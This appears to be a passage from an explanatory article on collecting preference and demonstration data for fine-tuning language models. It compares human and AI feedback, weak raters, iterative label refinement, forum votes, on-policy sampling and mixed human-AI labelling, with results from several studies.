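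The last row can be realistic when demonstrations come from an existing dataset, because they cost almost nothing, even though writing a new answer usually takes longer than judging two. A developer with a suitable dataset can use it for SFT, as OpenAI did with Reddit, and save the money for comparisons.

A theoretical paper, *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), also finds that a mixture is best under a fixed budget. It treats a preference as more informative than a model's own guess at the right answer, but cheaper than the right answer itself.

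### When raters are often wrong

In January 2025, a month before *Balancing the Budget* appeared, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt gave nearly the opposite advice in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. They studied tasks on which people make many mistakes, both when writing answers and when judging them.

Measuring the effect of the mistakes required tasks with known answers, so most of the tests used small models as stand-ins for unreliable people. In one test, Gemma 2B wrote demonstrations for school mathematics problems and judged pairs of answers, and the larger Mistral 7B learned from both. Other tests covered database queries and safe responses to instructions, and some trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

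After SFT on the small model's answers, the larger model made fewer mistakes than the small model, though more than it would have made after training on correct answers. Further training with DPO on the small model's comparisons improved the larger model little or not at all, and sometimes made it worse.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to conflicting demands on the KL penalty. A weak penalty let the model learn the small model's rating mistakes, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept it too close to the reference model to lose the errors it had picked up during SFT. When they replaced the small model's comparisons with perfect ones, DPO did improve the model, and a weak penalty worked best.

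They then used comparisons to correct the demonstrations instead. They split the demonstrations in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model answer the prompts from the half it hadn't seen, so that it couldn't repeat memorised answers. The rater compared each new answer with the existing demonstration and kept the better one. At most 15% of the demonstrations changed in each round. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the corrected set and repeated the process.

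A simple calculation shows why even a poor rater can help. Suppose 40% of the demonstrations are correct, the new answers are correct equally often, and the errors are unrelated. Exactly one of the two is correct in 48% of pairs, and both are correct in 16%. A rater who picks the correct one 7 times in 10 would raise the share of correct demonstrations to about 50% if there were no limit on changes. A rater who guesses leaves it at 40%. (Ye and colleagues say that any rater who is right more than half the time will improve the data, but this can fail if the new answers are much worse than the old ones.)

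Correcting the demonstrations improved the model more than DPO did in all four combinations of task and model. The rater was necessary, because replacing demonstrations with new answers that no rater had checked made the model worse.

Ye and colleagues also compared the methods using hurried human workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 seconds to a minute to make each comparison. When asked to explain a random forest, a machine-learning method, one worker described a natural forest missing from maps. Another worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation. After two rounds of 1,000 comparisons, correcting the demonstrations had again helped more than DPO.

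The two groups' advice applies in different conditions. Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics demonstrations had all passed a check against the known answer, so there was little to correct. A developer with sound demonstrations and competent raters should spend any further money on comparisons and train on them. If many demonstrations are wrong and raters often can't tell, because the work is too hard or too rushed, it is better to repair the demonstrations first. Ye and colleagues suggest that preference fine-tuning might still help after that. They tested only DPO, and a separate reward model might work better with bad raters.

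### Replacing raters with a language model

Anthropic introduced AI feedback in 2022 as part of a method called constitutional AI. People write a list of principles, and a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them. SFT then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model uses the principles to judge which of two answers is less harmful, and a reward model is trained on these judgements and human judgements of helpfulness. UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, extended AI feedback to general requests, using GPT-4 to score other models' answers.

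Lee and colleagues point out that Anthropic's model did better than one trained only with SFT, but that Anthropic hadn't directly compared human and AI feedback. Lee's team did so on Reddit summaries and on dialogue. They trained one reward model on existing human comparisons and another on the choices of the largest PaLM 2 model, then used each to train a much smaller PaLM 2 by reinforcement learning. People judged the results. The last column estimates the win rates if the answers had been equally long.

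| Task | Models compared | Win rate of the first | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | AI feedback against SFT | 71% | 59% |
| | Human feedback against SFT | 73% | 61% |
| | AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue | AI feedback against SFT | 63% | 61% |
| | Human feedback against SFT | 64% | 61% |
| | AI feedback against human feedback | 52% | 50% |

On these tasks, AI feedback was as good as human feedback, within the precision of the test. With both kinds of feedback, much of the gain in summaries came from length.

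On a third task, responding to harmful requests, people judged 64% of the SFT model's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained with human feedback and 88% for the model trained with AI feedback. But this measure covers only harm, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

The PaLM 2 models used as labellers were probably not just reproducing earlier human comparisons, because Google had tuned them to follow instructions but hadn't trained them with reinforcement learning. The largest model agreed with human raters' confident choices between summaries 78% of the time, and the smallest 63%.

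Even the smallest labeller was useful. A model trained on its choices beat the SFT model 68% of the time. After correcting for length, the rate was 59%, the same as with the largest labeller. Having the small labeller score each new summary directly, without a reward model, raised these rates to 74% and 65%. Even quite noisy judgements can be useful for training, as OpenAI's researchers had found with human raters.

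Lee and colleagues noticed that the model trained with human feedback sometimes invented details, such as an author's age, while the one trained with AI feedback sometimes wrote run-on sentences. But a check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

### Where AI raters fail

AI feedback works less well when a good judgement depends on knowing the right answer. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues at Tencent (2024) used GPT-3.5 to compare answers to many kinds of prompt, mainly in Chinese and English. People who checked samples of its choices agreed with 78% on open questions, but only 56% in mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, which is about chance level. GPT-3.5 tended to favour detailed answers with an attractive style.

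The model trained on these choices won more comparisons than before, but people found 11 fewer of its answers to the 240 test prompts satisfactory, a drop of 4.58 percentage points. The two measures can move in opposite directions because a judge can prefer the new answer to the old one even when both are useless. The sample is small, but the same thing happened with the Berkeley copies of ChatGPT.

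Li and colleagues fixed part of the problem by having GPT-3.5 first check each final answer against a known solution, then compare the reasoning in the correct ones. Agreement rose to 80% in mathematics and 82% on multiple-choice questions. After training on the new labels, the model's satisfaction rate was 2.08 points higher than before reinforcement learning, or 5 prompts in 240. Current models are far better at mathematics than GPT-3.5, but the same weakness can appear on any question too hard for the labeller.

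### Reading preferences from forum votes

Forum votes are cheaper still, because users have already cast them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs two comments on the same Reddit post and treats the higher-scoring one as preferred. StackLLaMA, a demonstration by Hugging Face, similarly used votes on Stack Exchange answers to train a reward model, then used that model to train a small LLaMA by reinforcement learning.

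A vote count depends on how many people see a comment as well as how good they think it is. An early comment read by 10,000 people gets 200 votes if 2% of them vote for it, while a later, better comment read by 1,000 people gets only 100 votes even if 10% vote for it. The Stanford dataset therefore uses only pairs in which the comment with more votes wasn't posted first. This removes the advantage of an early start, but people also vote for comments because they are funny, match the forum's opinions or come from someone they sympathise with.

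Lee and colleagues also tried the Stanford dataset. After they corrected for length, neither the human votes nor AI labels produced a model meaningfully better than the SFT model. Since AI labels failed as well, the votes may not be the only problem. Pairs of forum comments may contain too few examples of what makes an assistant's answer good.

Votes have been more useful for initial training and for filtering data. Askell and colleagues needed fewer purpose-made comparisons after first training on votes, and LIMA used Stack Exchange scores to choose demonstrations.

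### Asking the stronger model to write

A model good enough to judge answers can usually write them too. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suspected that researchers had overlooked this and so exaggerated the benefits of AI feedback. In many popular open recipes, GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations and the stronger GPT-4 made the comparisons. An improvement from training on the comparisons could therefore come from the stronger model rather than from the change of method.

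Researchers fine-tuned several open base models on the same set of prompts. In the usual recipe, the model went through SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's comparisons for the other 90%. With most base models, this raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over SFT on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But SFT on GPT-4's own answers to all the prompts did as well or better with every base model. When GPT-4 provided both the demonstrations and the comparisons, DPO added little or nothing. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

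The test should have favoured AI feedback. GPT-4 judged the final answers with the same instructions it had used to make the comparisons, so DPO trained the model to give answers that this judge preferred.

Sharma and colleagues offer a simple explanation, which can be illustrated with 100 possible answers to a question, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around 80th place and the student's around 40th. SFT moves the student towards the teacher's answers. Preference fine-tuning raises the probability of the student's better answers, but hardly any of those are near 80th place, so the student improves but still ends up behind. If the student could already produce some answers better than the teacher's, preference fine-tuning could improve it more than SFT.

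The choice of base model also affected the win rate more than the source of the student's answers in the comparisons did. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of the time after training on comparisons that included its own answers, and 68.5% when Llama 7B's answers replaced them. Llama 7B won 45.0% of the time with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral 7B's.

This result doesn't apply directly to human feedback. People judge answers more easily than they write them, so they can prefer answers that are better than the ones in their demonstrations. For a language model, comparing may take more work than writing, since it has to read two whole answers. GPT-4's answers also reflected OpenAI's own preference training.

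### When fresh samples matter

DPO normally learns from a fixed set of responses, while reinforcement learning keeps drawing new ones from the model. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) investigated when the new responses are worth the extra computing. A reward model scores the new responses, so they don't require more human judgements.

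The researchers controlled what counted as a good answer by basing preferences on length. In one test, shorter answers were always better, and the best answers were far shorter than those the reference model usually wrote. Updating on fresh samples moved the model towards short answers faster and further. In another test, the best length was the average in the data, which the model already produced often, and fresh samples made hardly any difference. In a third, the researchers shortened 95% of the responses in the comparisons so that the data no longer resembled the model's own answers, and the advantage of fresh samples grew.

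Fresh samples gave the same benefit on ordinary instructions with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Training twice on each batch of fresh responses may reduce the sampling needed, since in some tests it worked better than training once. Training many times on the same batch could do harm.

Tajwar and colleagues also found that methods such as DPO, which make bad answers less likely, generally did better than SFT on the preferred answers alone. SFT trains the model to give some probability to every good answer in the data. Methods that also push down bad answers can quickly concentrate probability on a few good ones. This is efficient, but it may be one reason preference fine-tuning reduces variety.

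This helps to explain why Sharma and colleagues found so little difference between methods. Their SFT data already contained GPT-4's answers, which were close to what GPT-4 preferred, so preference tuning had little probability left to shift. Raghavendra and colleagues had the opposite case in school mathematics, where their base model rarely wrote the step-by-step solutions that the comparisons rewarded.

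### Saving human judgement for hard cases

Lee and colleagues also tried combining human and AI feedback on summaries, but it didn't help. The model trained on both beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained on human feedback alone, and the difference was not significant. However, the AI had labelled the same dataset that people had already judged, so its labels could add little.

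More recently, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, divided the labelling between a language model and people. The language model labels every pair, and they train a reward model on those labels. They then look for pairs where the reward model's scores contradict the label or barely support it. If the scores strongly contradict the label, it is probably wrong and the program reverses it. People judge the doubtful pairs that come next in order of contradiction. The researchers train the next reward model on the corrected pairs and those the language model probably got right, then repeat the process.

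On Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogue data, this method produced labels about as accurate as a fully human set with 6 to 7% of the human work. For a dataset the size of OpenAI's, that would mean about 3,900 to 4,500 human judgements instead of 64,832. Models trained by DPO on the mixed labels did better than models trained on the fully human set. Xu and colleagues credit the careful selection of data, and some of the benefit may come from leaving out confusing pairs. The method assumes that the language model roughly understands the task from the start, because otherwise the reward model would learn the language model's errors as the normal pattern.

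*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a much larger version of this division of labour. Annotators checked a small set of comparisons, consulting search engines and language models where useful but making the final decisions themselves. Language models labelled many more, using similar human-checked examples as a guide. Whenever the reward model ranked a human-checked pair incorrectly, the program fetched up to eight similar pairs for labelling, so that new data targeted its errors. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the annotators stopped, and the models filtered tens of millions more pairs automatically.

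The final set had 26 million pairs, about 26 times as many as the rounds with human annotators had produced. But the pairs came from public datasets, and some already had human labels. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the set averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model tested, which had 70 billion parameters. Further tests confirmed that the human checks contributed to the result.

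Those benchmarks measure how well a reward model picks the better answer, but Lee and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on that alone. Their reward model trained on human comparisons of summaries was right 79.3% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 74.2%, yet the language models trained with these reward models were equally good.

Developers can also use scarce human time to collect explanations. *EnGRICH* (2026) trains a reward model on 60,000 comparisons covering general assistance, mathematics, code, safety, instruction following and writing. Of these, 12,000 include criticism based on what people wrote about the responses, and the other 48,000 include only which response was chosen.
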